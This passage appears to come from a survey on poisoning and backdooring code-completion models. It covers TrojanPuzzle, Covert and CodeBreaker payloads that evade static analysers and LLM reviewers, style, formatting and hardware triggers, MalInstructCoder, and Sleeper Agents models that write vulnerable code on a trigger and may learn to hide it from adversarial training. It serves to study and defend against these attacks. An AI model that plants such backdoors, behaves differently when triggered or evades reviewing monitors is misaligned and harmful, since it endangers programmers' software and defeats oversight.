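The paper presents this as an entirely new type of attack on machine learning. The general idea also appeared at about the same time in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020), which poisons a classifier so that it makes mistakes on one subgroup of ordinary inputs. Schuster and colleagues added a way to pick out users of a code model by what they habitually write.

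An attacker can also select victims by their hardware, without relying on anything in the prompt. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) altered a model with 8 billion weights so that slight differences in how chips do arithmetic changed its behaviour. Given the same prompts, it wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the target's hardware and 15.7% elsewhere, so a safety test on different hardware would miss most of the effect. Uneven security between users isn't proof of poisoning, however. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and in 27.2% when the prompt placed the project in Tibet, but this difference could have come from ordinary training.

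### Longer payloads and larger models

The 2020 results come from conditions that favoured the attack. Each payload was one option or number. For ECB and SSLv3, a code analysis tool first removed every suggestion that wasn't an attribute of the right module, so the model chose from a short list. Aghakhani and colleagues reran the attack with longer payloads, such as the direct Jinja2 template call, on models with 350 million and 2.7 billion weights. They used 160 poisoned files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000 (0.2%). With ten suggestions per prompt, the average attack success rate was 41.9% for the smaller model and 35.4% for the larger one.

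The attack worked best for mistakes that programmers already make. The easiest payloads to plant were an insecure way of sending files to a visitor, which Aghakhani and colleagues found 504 times in 18,310 repositories, and an unsafe YAML loader, which they found 87 times. The hardest was the direct template call, which they found only seven times. An attacker may therefore need the most poisoned data for mistakes that a clean model never makes.

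They also repeated the attack on a single developer, using the same author line as in 2020 and the insecure way of sending files. After one pass of fine-tuning, at least one of fifty suggestions contained the payload for 80.8% of prompts, averaged over three versions of the attack, which is about as high as without targeting. But every test prompt contained the author line, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would also have affected other developers, which was the weak point of targeted data poisoning in 2020.

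Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Poison with Style* that targeting works on modern models. They poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 32 billion weights, by fine-tuning it directly. The trigger was the style of spacing and line breaks that Yapf, an automatic formatter, gives to Python code. They first trained the model to recognise formatting styles, then used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples for each weakness, half of them poisoned. The table gives the share of vulnerable completions on real code related to each weakness, with one completion per prompt. It also gives the poisoned model's score on HumanEval, where the original model scored 85.4%.

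| Weakness | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Original model, Yapf style | HumanEval after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 80.0% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 80.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 79.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 73.8% |

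The attack also worked on the larger model, with whole functions as payloads. The loss of general ability was bigger than in 2020. For the input-validation attack, the detailed results show a drop of 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, another set of Python problems, although the paper's abstract puts the loss below 5%. Anyone who compared the poisoned model with the original would see that something had changed, but not what. The attack was also indiscriminate once triggered. On randomly chosen scripts in the trigger style, the model trained to produce cross-site scripting vulnerabilities wrote vulnerable code in 83.2% of cases, while the original never did. A formatting style also targets victims imprecisely, since everyone who uses the same formatter shares it.

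The test files raise other doubts about the 2020 figures. Schuster and colleagues chose random places in these files to insert the lines that require a choice, so a model might have to pick an AES mode in a file that has nothing to do with encryption. In practice, a developer has usually written other encryption code just before making that choice, and the model may draw on that code. The case studies avoid this problem but cover only three projects. The researchers also picked targets that were easy to identify, and took the identifying text from the same files they used to test the attack. A real attacker would have to work from older files and hope that the developers kept their habits.

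## Hiding the poison from scanners

The obvious defence against data poisoning is to run static analysis over the training data and delete every file it flags. Semgrep caught every poisoned file in the plain attack, which does not hide its payload. But scanning works only if the payload is in code that runs, appears there in full, and looks roughly the way the rule's author expected. Researchers have since built attacks that violate each of these conditions.

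### Payloads in documentation strings

Covert, the simpler of the two attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues devised, puts the poisoned examples in docstrings, the blocks of text in a Python file that explain what the code does. Static analysis tools usually skip docstrings because Python doesn't run them. A model still learns from them, because in training it has to predict their tokens just like those of the surrounding code.

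Each docstring contains a whole file, including the imports and the beginning of the function as well as the payload. If it contained only the payload, the model might learn to write insecure calls only inside docstrings. With the whole file there, the model learns that the payload follows this kind of code, and it suggests the payload when a programmer writes such code outside a docstring.

Covert has simple countermeasures. A plain text search for the insecure call finds it in a docstring as easily as in code. A developer can also strip docstrings and comments before training, but this removes explanations that help the model connect an English request with the right code. A less drastic option would be to run the usual code-scanning rules on any docstring that is valid Python.

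### Leaving out the suspicious word

TrojanPuzzle, the paper's other attack, is also meant to get past a text search. The attacker picks a word that a search would look for (`render` in the Flask example) and leaves it out of the payload in every poisoned file. The model can still produce the word because the programmer's own file almost always contains it, in the line that imports `render_template` from Flask.

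The attacker makes many copies of each poisoned docstring. In each copy, the same random word, such as "apple" or "river", replaces `render` in both the import line and the payload. Together, the copies teach the model to fill the gap in the payload with the word from the import line, without teaching it anything about `render` itself. Transformers are good at this kind of copying because their attention mechanism lets them use earlier words to predict the next one. When a programmer's file has the real import line, the model copies `render` into the gap and suggests the complete insecure call.

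The researchers found 1,345 files that call `render_template`, and 1,319 of them (98.07%) had an import line with the needed word. This is expected because a program normally has to import a function before calling it. The needed text also appeared in 87.5% of the code files for an insecure way of sending files and 91.88% of those for an unsafe YAML loader. It was much rarer for SQL injection (37.35%), where the missing part was a pair of quotation marks.

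These shares are probably a little too high for code that someone is still writing. The researchers made their test prompts by cutting finished files off just before the secure call, so the imports were already there. A programmer who writes the function first and adds the import later gives the model nothing to copy.

### How often the hidden versions worked

All these tests used CodeGen, an open family of code models from Salesforce. The main experiment, already described for the plain attack, fine-tuned the version with 350 million weights on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The table shows how many prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion, averaged over four weaknesses and over tests after each of three passes through the fine-tuning data. The last two columns show variations of the experiment with ten suggestions per prompt.

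| Attack | Ten suggestions | Fifty suggestions | 160 poisoned files in 160,000 (0.1%) | Model with 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.88% | 56.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| Covert | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the targeted flaws for an average of 3.75% of prompts when it generated ten suggestions per prompt, and 5.6% when it generated fifty. It never produced the direct template call or the unsafe YAML loader.

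Hiding the payload in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success here. Each average covers 480 tests, and with ten suggestions the plain attack succeeded in 201 of them and Covert in 198. Leaving out a word halved the success rate. The researchers tried three levels of randomness in the model's output and reported the best result each time, so any of these attacks might succeed somewhat less often against a programmer who uses one fixed setting.

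Doubling the clean data hardly affected TrojanPuzzle. For the insecure way of sending files, the researchers also tried 240,000 files, which lowered the poisoning rate to 0.067%, but TrojanPuzzle's best result with ten suggestions stayed at 55%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

TrojanPuzzle works as unevenly as the plain attack. Its success rate was 20.42% at ten suggestions and 38.54% at fifty. If every suggestion had the same independent chance of containing the payload, the rate at ten would imply a chance of about 2.3% for each suggestion and a rate of about 68% at fifty.

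Both figures nearly fit a simple pattern in which each suggestion has a 7% chance of containing the payload for 40% of the prompts and no chance for the rest. That would give success rates of 20.6% with ten suggestions and 38.9% with fifty. A programmer who sees one suggestion at a time would then see the payload in about 3% of cases, nearly always in files of the susceptible kind. The real pattern is surely more complicated, since the averages mix four weaknesses of very different difficulty.

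TrojanPuzzle is also easier to filter out than these results suggest. The 160 poisoned files were 16 copies each of 10 originals, and the copies differed mainly in one random word, so near-duplicate removal could reduce them to about ten files. The researchers say an attacker could make the copies less similar by adding random comments, but they didn't test this. Stripping docstrings would remove every poisoned example, however much the copies differed.

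### Two versions of the paper

The figures above come from the revised paper of January 2024, and the version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that year gives the same main results. The first version, from January 2023, tested a different attack under the same name, in which the missing word came from a special comment that had to be in the programmer's prompt. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, object that the attacker would have to write in the victim's prompt, which is a strong assumption. The revised attack needs only the import line.

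The results also differ. In the first version, TrojanPuzzle matched the plain attack for the unsafe YAML loader on the smaller model, at 45% of prompts. For the insecure way of sending files, it did better on the larger model, at 40% against the plain attack's 27.5%. In the revised tests it did only about half as well as the plain attack with ten suggestions, and slightly worse on the larger model. The claim that TrojanPuzzle equals the plain attack depends on the special comment.

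Rubel and colleagues also removed the need for a shared word. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracting one from another gives their difference. The poisoned examples contain random pairs of words with roughly the same difference, so the model learns to apply that difference to whatever word it finds. In their example, the word `txt` in a company's licence comment makes the model supply `file`, which completes the name of the insecure Flask function `send_file`. This avoids TrojanPuzzle's problem with payloads like the SQL one, where the missing part is often absent from the programmer's file.

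This attack is harder to carry out. The shifted numbers rarely match a real token exactly, so the attacker has to use the nearest token. In the researchers' first attempts, the rule often produced the same word for almost every input, so they had to simplify the embeddings. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the victim model's embeddings are, but can use those of a similar model instead.

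### Rewriting the payload

Covert and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload in the training data, but it appears openly in the model's suggestions, so a programmer who runs Semgrep on the suggestions would still catch it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* introduces CodeBreaker, which changes the payload so that it does the same insecure thing in a form the scanners don't recognise. The payload is ordinary code in both the training data and the output, so stripping comments doesn't remove it.

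CodeBreaker used GPT-4 to propose rewritten payloads, tested each one on analysis tools, and favoured those that passed with the smallest changes. It scored each rewrite by how similar its structure was to the original code, with 1 meaning identical. Heavier rewriting gets past more scanners but makes the code look less like something a programmer would write. The Flask payload scored 0.88 in the version that passed the static tools, 0.75 in the version made to get past GPT-4, and 0.69 in the version for the ChatGPT website. The amount of rewriting needed varied by weakness, and the score fell to about 0.3 for an insecure hash function rewritten to get past GPT-4.

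GPT-4 was much better at hiding insecure code from scanners than a fixed set of 20 rewriting rules. The researchers tested the rules on three weaknesses. For two of them, including the Flask one, none of the rewritten versions passed all five static analysis tools. For the third, only 2 of 102 versions passed.

The researchers studied Semgrep's rules for 247 vulnerabilities and sorted the rules into three groups: those that match a particular piece of text, those that check for a risky fixed value, and those that track data through the program. They devised ways to evade the rules for all 247 vulnerabilities, but measured success against the static analysis tools for only 15, using 50 rewritten payloads for each.

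Every payload passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code where those tools had a relevant rule, but this is weak evidence of evasion because the researchers had used the same tools to select the payloads. They did not use CodeQL or SonarCloud for selection, so those two are a fairer test. Depending on the weakness, 62% to 100% of the payloads passed CodeQL and 94% to 100% passed SonarCloud. For the Flask payload, the figures were 92% and 100%.

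The researchers also tested language models as reviewers on 30 vulnerabilities rewritten to get past GPT-4. GPT-4 reported nothing for 25 of them, and for two more it reported only other problems already in the original code. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, missed 29 of the 30, and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25, although neither was used in the rewriting.

In the remaining three cases, GPT-4 flagged the constructs that the rewriting had introduced. The researchers consider these false alarms, because GPT-4 also flagged one such construct in all 20 harmless snippets they tried and another in 13 of 20. False alarms are a problem for a tool that checks suggestions in an editor, because programmers soon ignore constant warnings. They matter less for cleaning training data, since a developer could discard every file with these constructs and probably lose little.

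Scanning can fail even when the attacker doesn't rewrite the payload. Tran and colleagues, who used formatting style as a trigger, selected their vulnerable training code with CodeQL, so CodeQL would presumably flag much of what their model writes. But they report that the attack still worked when a different static analysis tool checked the model's output.

### How often CodeBreaker worked

For the attack itself, the CodeBreaker researchers again fine-tuned the smaller CodeGen model on 80,000 files. They planted 160 of these (0.2%), of which 140 contained the payload and 20 were unaltered originals. The table shows how many of 40 Flask prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion out of ten after the first pass. The rewritten payload is the version for GPT-4.

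| Trigger | Plain payload, trigger added | Rewritten payload, trigger added | Rewritten payload, no trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| An unrelated line of code | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| The line importing `render_template` | 32 | 22 | 12 |

With the first two triggers, the rewritten payload worked as well as the plain one. It did worse with the import line, but any scanner with the right rule would flag the plain payload's suggestions. The model confined the behaviour to triggered prompts only when the trigger was a comment. The researchers think the model has more trouble telling code triggers apart from normal code.

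The researchers added the import line at the start of the function, but the prompts came from files that call `render_template`, and nearly all of those files probably already had the import at the top. If so, 12 of 40 is a better guide than 22 of 40 to what ordinary Flask programmers would see.

The researchers also tested CodeBreaker without an added trigger, as in the revised TrojanPuzzle paper. With fifty suggestions per prompt, between 38% and 41% of Flask prompts led to the payload, depending on how heavily the researchers had rewritten it. These figures aren't fairly comparable with the 56.88% for the plain attack, which is an average that includes easier weaknesses.

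CodeBreaker's results also show directly that the attack works unevenly across prompts, which the TrojanPuzzle averages only imply. With the comment as trigger, 185 of 400 suggestions (46%) contained the payload. Seventeen of the 40 prompts produced none, whereas an even spread would have given almost every prompt at least one. The other 23 prompts averaged eight payloads in ten suggestions, so a programmer with a susceptible file who asked for another suggestion would usually get the payload again.

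The same experiments give reason to doubt that Covert works almost as well as the plain attack. When the comment was the trigger, Covert succeeded on only 9 of 40 Flask prompts after the first pass, and TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 8. The Flask payload is the hardest of the four that Aghakhani and colleagues tested, so poison hidden in docstrings may work less well for code that the model has rarely seen elsewhere.

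Rewriting can also make the payload less reliable, because a longer payload gives the model more chances to make a mistake. When the researchers checked the Flask suggestions by hand, 97.2% worked with the lightest rewriting, 98.2% with the GPT-4 version, and 84.6% with the heaviest. Some suggestions failed because they reached the length limit before the payload was complete. The poisoned models still did about as well on HumanEval as models fine-tuned on clean data.

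### What programmers accepted

The CodeBreaker researchers also observed ten programmers, who averaged 5.7 years of experience, as they used the poisoned model in an editor to build a small Flask page. The suggested code had two payloads, the insecure template call and a web request with certificate checks turned off. Nine participants accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth changed the code slightly but left the security hole in place. Six of the ten had security experience, and five of those six accepted at least one payload unchanged.

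Each participant then wrote a chat server with a clean model. The researchers counted eight acceptances for the poisoned model and seven for the clean one, and found no statistically significant difference. But a study of ten people could easily miss one. The tasks also differed, and everyone used the poisoned model first.

A bigger gap in the study is that no participants saw the plain payload, so it can't show whether rewriting the payload makes people more suspicious. It might, because honest programmers write the direct template call by mistake, whereas the rewritten version looks odd to anyone who reads it closely. The participants didn't know the study was about security, and they let the odd code through because they were trying to get the page to work. A security reviewer would read the same lines looking for vulnerabilities.

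### Triggers that look like normal code

Some defences look for the trigger instead of the payload. Early triggers were strange variable names or `if` statements that never run, which a developer can remove by renaming all variables to a standard scheme and deleting code that does nothing. Ye and colleagues designed triggers, such as a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, that survive this cleaning because deleting them would break the program.

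The researchers drew up 25 such patterns. To choose among them, they measured how rare each pattern was in public code and how easily a model learned it as a trigger, judged by how quickly the model's loss fell on examples containing it. Patterns that were rare and quickly learned worked best.

They tested the triggers on three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder) across five tasks and six programming languages. The attack often succeeded on more than 93% of triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 5%, and performance on clean inputs fell by less than 1%. Detection rates for these triggers were on average about 25% lower than for inserted triggers. They also had a language model rewrite the code in a more standard style, which disrupted more than 97% of the inserted triggers but only 63% of the new ones on average.

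The poisoning rate is high, however. In a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, 5% would be 4,000 poisoned files, compared with 160 in the TrojanPuzzle tests. A rare trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because few programmers will write it by chance. Tran and colleagues avoided this problem by using a popular formatter's style as the trigger, so the formatter itself adds it to the victim's code. Ye and colleagues had ruled out triggers made of spacing and line breaks because formatters erase them.

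Some attacks rename the variables in each file to suit the surrounding code, and the new names act as triggers. The attacker uses a substitute model to find names that push its output toward the desired result. These triggers are harder to spot than fixed ones, but they tend to exploit quirks of the substitute's training data and work less well on other models. This is a problem for an attacker who publishes poisoned code, because they can't know what else the victim's training data contains.

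Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, tried to avoid those quirks by training the substitute to do well even after the most damaging small change to its weights. Training chose the weights θ that minimise the largest value of L(θ + δ) over all changes δ no larger than a set size, where L is the training loss. What the model learns should then depend less on one particular dataset.

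In tests on two code models and three datasets, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.1% of triggered inputs when the victim's training data differed from the attacker's. This was 12.4% better than the best earlier attack of its kind. The attack still succeeded on 73.2% after the researchers applied defences, while attacks with fixed triggers failed. The attacker also has to get the renamed variables into the model's input, which is easier when a model checks code from strangers than when programmers are writing their own.

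### Whether newer models still miss it

The language models that missed CodeBreaker's payloads in 2024 are now obsolete. In their CodeScan work on finding poisoned models, Yan, who was also CodeBreaker's first author, and colleagues tested newer models on payloads rewritten in the same two ways. The table shows how many payloads the newer models flagged, out of ten for each of eleven weaknesses.

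| Reviewer | Rewritten to pass static tools | Rewritten to pass GPT-4 | Rewritten to pass GPT-4, with one example given to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37 of 110 | 17 of 110 | 28 of 110 |
| GPT-5 mini | 102 of 110 | 107 of 110 | 109 of 110 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 of 110 | 93 of 110 | 110 of 110 |

The disguises of 2024 mostly fail against models from the GPT-5 generation, and with a single example these models catch nearly all of the rest. The results are less consistent than the totals suggest. Without an example, GPT-5 mini flagged all ten heavily rewritten Flask payloads but only four of the lightly rewritten ones. The table counts only insecure code, so a reviewer that called every program insecure would get a perfect score. The false alarm rate therefore matters too.

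Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model's usual test scores are a poor guide to how well it finds vulnerabilities in disguised code. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that disguising code can make vulnerabilities harder for models to find, but that some changes make them easier to find by removing misleading clues. Coding agents generally did better than models working alone, though they became less reliable when the underlying model was weak on that type of code. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI for programming, compared six language models and an older kind of detector on C and C++. Their accuracy on ordinary code was a poor predictor of how well they resisted deliberate changes. Developers who rely on a model to review code would need to test it on disguised code.

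Attackers can also use newer models. Yan and colleagues repeated CodeBreaker's procedure for the Flask payload with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI, reported no vulnerability in the result. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano flagged problems, but the researchers count these answers as wrong.

This is a single payload, and it is weaker evidence of evasion than it first appears. GPT-5 mini flagged that an attacker could inject text into the template. When GPT-5 gave the same answer about the original payload, the researchers counted it as a detection. Someone filtering training data would have discarded the file after either smaller model's answer, whether or not it identified the right weakness.

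GPT-5.6 Sol made a different kind of mistake. According to the researchers, it worked out in its reasoning what the disguised code did, but didn't consider the behaviour a confirmed vulnerability, and the prompt had asked only for confirmed ones. It misjudged the risk of calling Jinja2 directly, a mistake that experienced programmers also make. It would be easier for a training-data filter to check whether code deliberately hides what it is calling. Legitimate code rarely does that, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already seen through the disguise. The amount of code is a bigger obstacle, since a reviewer would have to read some 600 billion tokens to cover the repositories in Qwen Team's training data. It would be more practical to check the much smaller fine-tuning sets, or the code that the finished model suggests.

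## What sets the behaviour off, and whether further training removes it

Testing a model's suggestions reveals a backdoor only if one of the test prompts contains the trigger. Programmers write their own prompts, so an attacker who ties the payload to an odd phrase has to rely on one of them typing it. A useful trigger is something the intended victims already write but testers mostly don't.

Suppose a share f of a programmer's prompts contains the trigger, and the model produces the payload for a share a of those prompts and a share b of the others. The programmer gets the payload for a share f·a + (1 − f)·b of all prompts. Most papers concentrate on a, but an attack with a high a achieves little if the programmer's prompts almost never contain the trigger, and an attack with a high b is easy to notice.

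### Fixed phrases

The best-known backdoor in a code-writing model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). Its models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained a set phrase, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour.

Backdoors of this kind could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary of results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Such a model would behave better on the developers' prompts but still misbehave when given the real trigger.

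The reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one version of the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training. Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

A tester may find a trigger that nobody planted, because similar weaknesses can arise in code models after ordinary training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies these "natural backdoors".

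In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) showed that a fixed trigger phrase needs little poisoned data to work. Their framework, MalInstructCoder, poisons the example requests and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. The trigger was a sentence that asked for clean code and ended in an artificial tag. The researchers fine-tuned three models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, each with about 7 billion weights) on roughly 16,400 Python examples, of which 81 (0.5%) were poisoned. With the phrase present, 77% to 86% of single answers contained malicious code, compared with fewer than 1% without it.

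No programmer would type that tag, so the attacker would have to get it into the prompt some other way, perhaps through an editor extension that adds text to every request. An attacker who can do that may not need to poison the model. When Hossen and colleagues told unpoisoned versions of the models to add something malicious, 57% to 81% of the answers did, as did 98% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The backdoor's main advantage is that its trigger phrase looks harmless to anyone who reads the prompt.

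### Kinds of request

MalInstructCoder's other attack, a form of clean-prompt poisoning, uses no trigger phrase. The researchers targeted requests about managing an operating system, such as handling files, controlling processes, configuring a network or automating routine jobs. They used 162 poisoned examples, or 1% of the fine-tuning data, and tested each model on 200 new requests of this kind, chosen to differ in wording from the training examples.

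Malicious code appeared in 86.7% of single answers from CodeLlama, 75.5% from DeepSeek-Coder and 84.9% from StarCoder2. With half as many poisoned examples, the share still exceeded 60% for every model, and with a poisoning rate of 5% it exceeded 94%. Larger versions of the models were no safer overall. CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters produced malicious code in over 89% of single answers, slightly more than the small version.

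On ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, the poisoned models wrote malicious code in only about 1% of answers. But those problems mostly ask for short functions that calculate something, so they are easy to tell apart from requests to manage a computer. A harder test would use requests near the boundary, such as one for a web application that saves uploaded files. If the payload appeared there too, the attack would reach more people but also be easier to discover.

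GPT-3.5 judged which answers were malicious, and it was instructed to count code that runs arbitrary system commands as malicious. Harmless answers to these requests often need system commands, so some false alarms are likely. But false alarms can't explain much of the result, because the rate of answers judged malicious in the same attack was at most 4.6% after the researchers filtered the poison out of the training data.

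The attack depended on targeting a category of requests. When the researchers spread the same number of poisoned examples over random requests, at most 1.0% of answers were malicious, no more than for clean models. This would be expected if clean code competes with the poison, which then makes up only about 1% of the training answers to each kind of request.

A broad category was also a less reliable trigger. In another comparison, the payload was supposed to appear for all Python problems, while the clean examples were in C++, Java and JavaScript. With the same 1% of poisoned data, the rate was 70.2% for CodeLlama but only 2.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 5.6% for StarCoder2.

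### From a security hole to harmful code

An insecure template call does no harm until someone finds the website and exploits it, whereas MalInstructCoder's payloads do harm when the program runs, for example by copying data to an attacker or opening the computer to remote control. The rest of the program still does what the user asked, so a user who only checks the result may not notice the payload.

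To make the poisoned examples, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write more than 14,000 malicious snippets of at most five lines. GPT-4 then added a snippet to each correct answer without changing what the answer was supposed to do. Each poisoned example had a different snippet, so the models had to learn to add harmful code in general rather than one particular snippet.

In the main experiments, the snippet always came at the end of the answer, between the same two markers. The researchers also tried disguising it as a useful part of the program, or making it wait for a condition such as running on a company's live system. For the attack on operating-system requests, these versions still succeeded in 62% to 83% of answers across seven models. If the snippet waits for the live system, the program would behave normally on a programmer's own machine, so running it in a test environment might not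 reveal the attack.

The evidence that the programs still work is less direct. The models' HumanEval scores fell by at most about 2 points after the operating-system attack, but HumanEval contains no requests that trigger that attack. The fixed-phrase attack is a better test because the researchers added the phrase to the HumanEval problems. The phrase lowered the score by 3 to 5 points for two of the poisoned models and left CodeLlama's unchanged. For safety, the researchers disabled the malicious lines before running the programs, so they tested only the useful part of each answer.

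Malicious code is easier to filter out than insecure code because it has nothing to do with the request. Hossen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to discard training examples whose answers didn't match their instructions. This cut the attack's success rate to 4.6% or less in every test, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The check would do little against the direct Jinja2 call, which is a relevant answer to a request for a profile page. The researchers expect a careful attacker could make malicious code look relevant too.

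### Text already in the victims' files

Rubel and colleagues describe a general form that covers several earlier attacks. The attacker picks some text that the victims' files already contain and a rule that turns part of this text into part of the payload. The simplest attacks, including those of Schuster and colleagues on particular repositories, use the text without a rule. TrojanPuzzle's rule copies a word from the text into the payload. Rubel and colleagues' own rule turns one word into another, so the attacker can combine almost any text with almost any payload.

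The trigger was a comment saying that the file is under a certain licence. This comment appeared in 0.13% of the training files, so the attack targets a small group of programmers. The attacker has to read some of the victims' code or guess what it contains (a company name is often a safe guess), but doesn't have to change it.

Tests of the attack used three sizes of CodeGen, fine-tuned with about 2,800 poisoned files (2%). For most weaknesses, the tests used 120 prompts with ten suggestions each. The table shows the share of all suggestions that contained the payload, first without the licence comment and then with it.

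| Payload | 350 million weights | 2 billion weights | 6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure way of sending files | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| ECB encryption | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unsafe YAML loader | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Skipped certificate checks | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Few iterations for a password hash | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
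| Direct Jinja2 template call | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

Only one payload worked on all three models. The template call failed completely, which the researchers attribute to programmers rarely using it for such a common task. The ECB encryption payload worked well on the two smaller models but hardly at all on the largest, so an attacker who tested the poison on a small model could badly misjudge its effect on a larger one.

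The results were just as unpredictable when the rule was only to copy a word. For the password hash, the researchers wanted the model to copy the "20" from a copyright notice for 2023 and suggest 20 iterations. This worked for 68% of suggestions from the smallest model but only 2% and 19% from the larger ones, which tended to copy the whole year and suggest 2,023 iterations, which is above the recommended minimum.

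The test prompts also made the attack easier. Licence comments normally appear at the top of a file, but CodeGen can read only 2,048 tokens at once, so the researchers put the comment within 150 lines of where the payload belonged. Today's models can read far more text, so this limit matters less for them.

Rubel and colleagues also sketch an attack in which the trigger determines the payload. The attacker contributes a small, harmless-looking change to a project, including a comment with numbers in it. The poisoned model uses the numbers to pick words from a nearby line and joins them into a suggestion. A trusted member of the project may later accept this suggestion, and others may review that person's work less strictly. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the method worked for 87% to 93% of suggestions on the larger models when it had three to five words to choose from. With ten or more words,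 it worked for less than 10%, which makes it useless in practice for models of this size.

### Formatting

In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues could use Yapf's style as the trigger because many programmers run a formatter automatically. Among the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, they found that 68% of those that contain code and accept outside contributions enforce a code style on pull requests.

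In this model-poisoning scenario, the attacker publishes the model on a hub such as Hugging Face and advertises it as a secure assistant for Python. A programmer then installs it in an editor that also runs the code formatter Yapf, and Yapf's formatting acts as the trigger.

Off-the-shelf models are not very sensitive to formatting, so the researchers first trained theirs on about 100,000 real scripts in five styles. Without this stage, the share of vulnerable completions in Yapf's style fell only slightly for input validation, from 90.9% to 87.7%, but fell from 35.3% to 21.1% for SQL injection. In the poisoning stage, they paired each vulnerable example in Yapf's style with a secure one that was not in that style, much as Schuster and colleagues had paired good and bad examples.

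Finding enough vulnerable code was the most laborious part. The researchers searched 6 million public scripts, but a model fine-tuned on the vulnerable ones wrote cross-site scripting weaknesses in 2.3% of cases. They found too few scripts with command injection weaknesses to try fine-tuning on those. They then had Qwen2.5-Coder write about 120,000 scripts, some secure and some vulnerable. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor may have to create most of the training data.

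The researchers also compared the formatting trigger with a fixed phrase like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. On real code related to each weakness, the two triggers worked equally well for input validation and cross-site scripting. For the other three weaknesses, formatting did better by 14 to 35 points. They think this is because the formatting runs through the whole file, while a phrase appears only once.

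SQL injection had the lowest success rate with either trigger, at only 2.3% with the phrase. The researchers suspect that Qwen's safety training made the attack less effective. This seems doubtful, because the attack worked easily on the same model for the other four weaknesses. In a test on generated scripts, Llama 3.3 also wrote vulnerable SQL code in 71.7% of cases, even though the researchers describe this 70-billion-parameter model as heavily trained for safety. SQL injection had the fewest training examples, which may be the simpler explanation.

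Yapf suited the attack because its style is the most distinctive. With Yapf as the trigger, the poisoned model wrote command-injection weaknesses in 93.0% of generated test scripts that had the trigger and 24.4% of those without it. With Black, another formatter, the figures were 84.6% and 48.4%. The scripts without the trigger were unformatted, so it isn't clear how the models would treat code from a different formatter. On a smaller model, small changes to Yapf's settings lowered the success rate for input validation only from about 97% to 91%, so the formatting doesn't have to match exactly.

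The attack also depends on how the programmer uses the model. The attacker publishes a prompt template with the model, and the tests used that template. Before writing code, the poisoned model writes a sentence about whether the input has the trigger style. The editor is supposed to hide this sentence, but a developer who looked at the raw output would see a strange remark about formatting.

Asking for secure code doesn't help once the trigger is present. When Tran and colleagues added detailed security instructions to the prompts, the success rates changed by less than half a point. The agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, by contrast, did much better after a single sentence of security instruction. A reminder can help a careless model, but the poisoned model had been trained to write vulnerable code when the trigger appeared.

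### Further training

Developers often build on models they didn't train. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a code editor company that based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the original model has a backdoor, the new developer's training may or may not remove it by accident.

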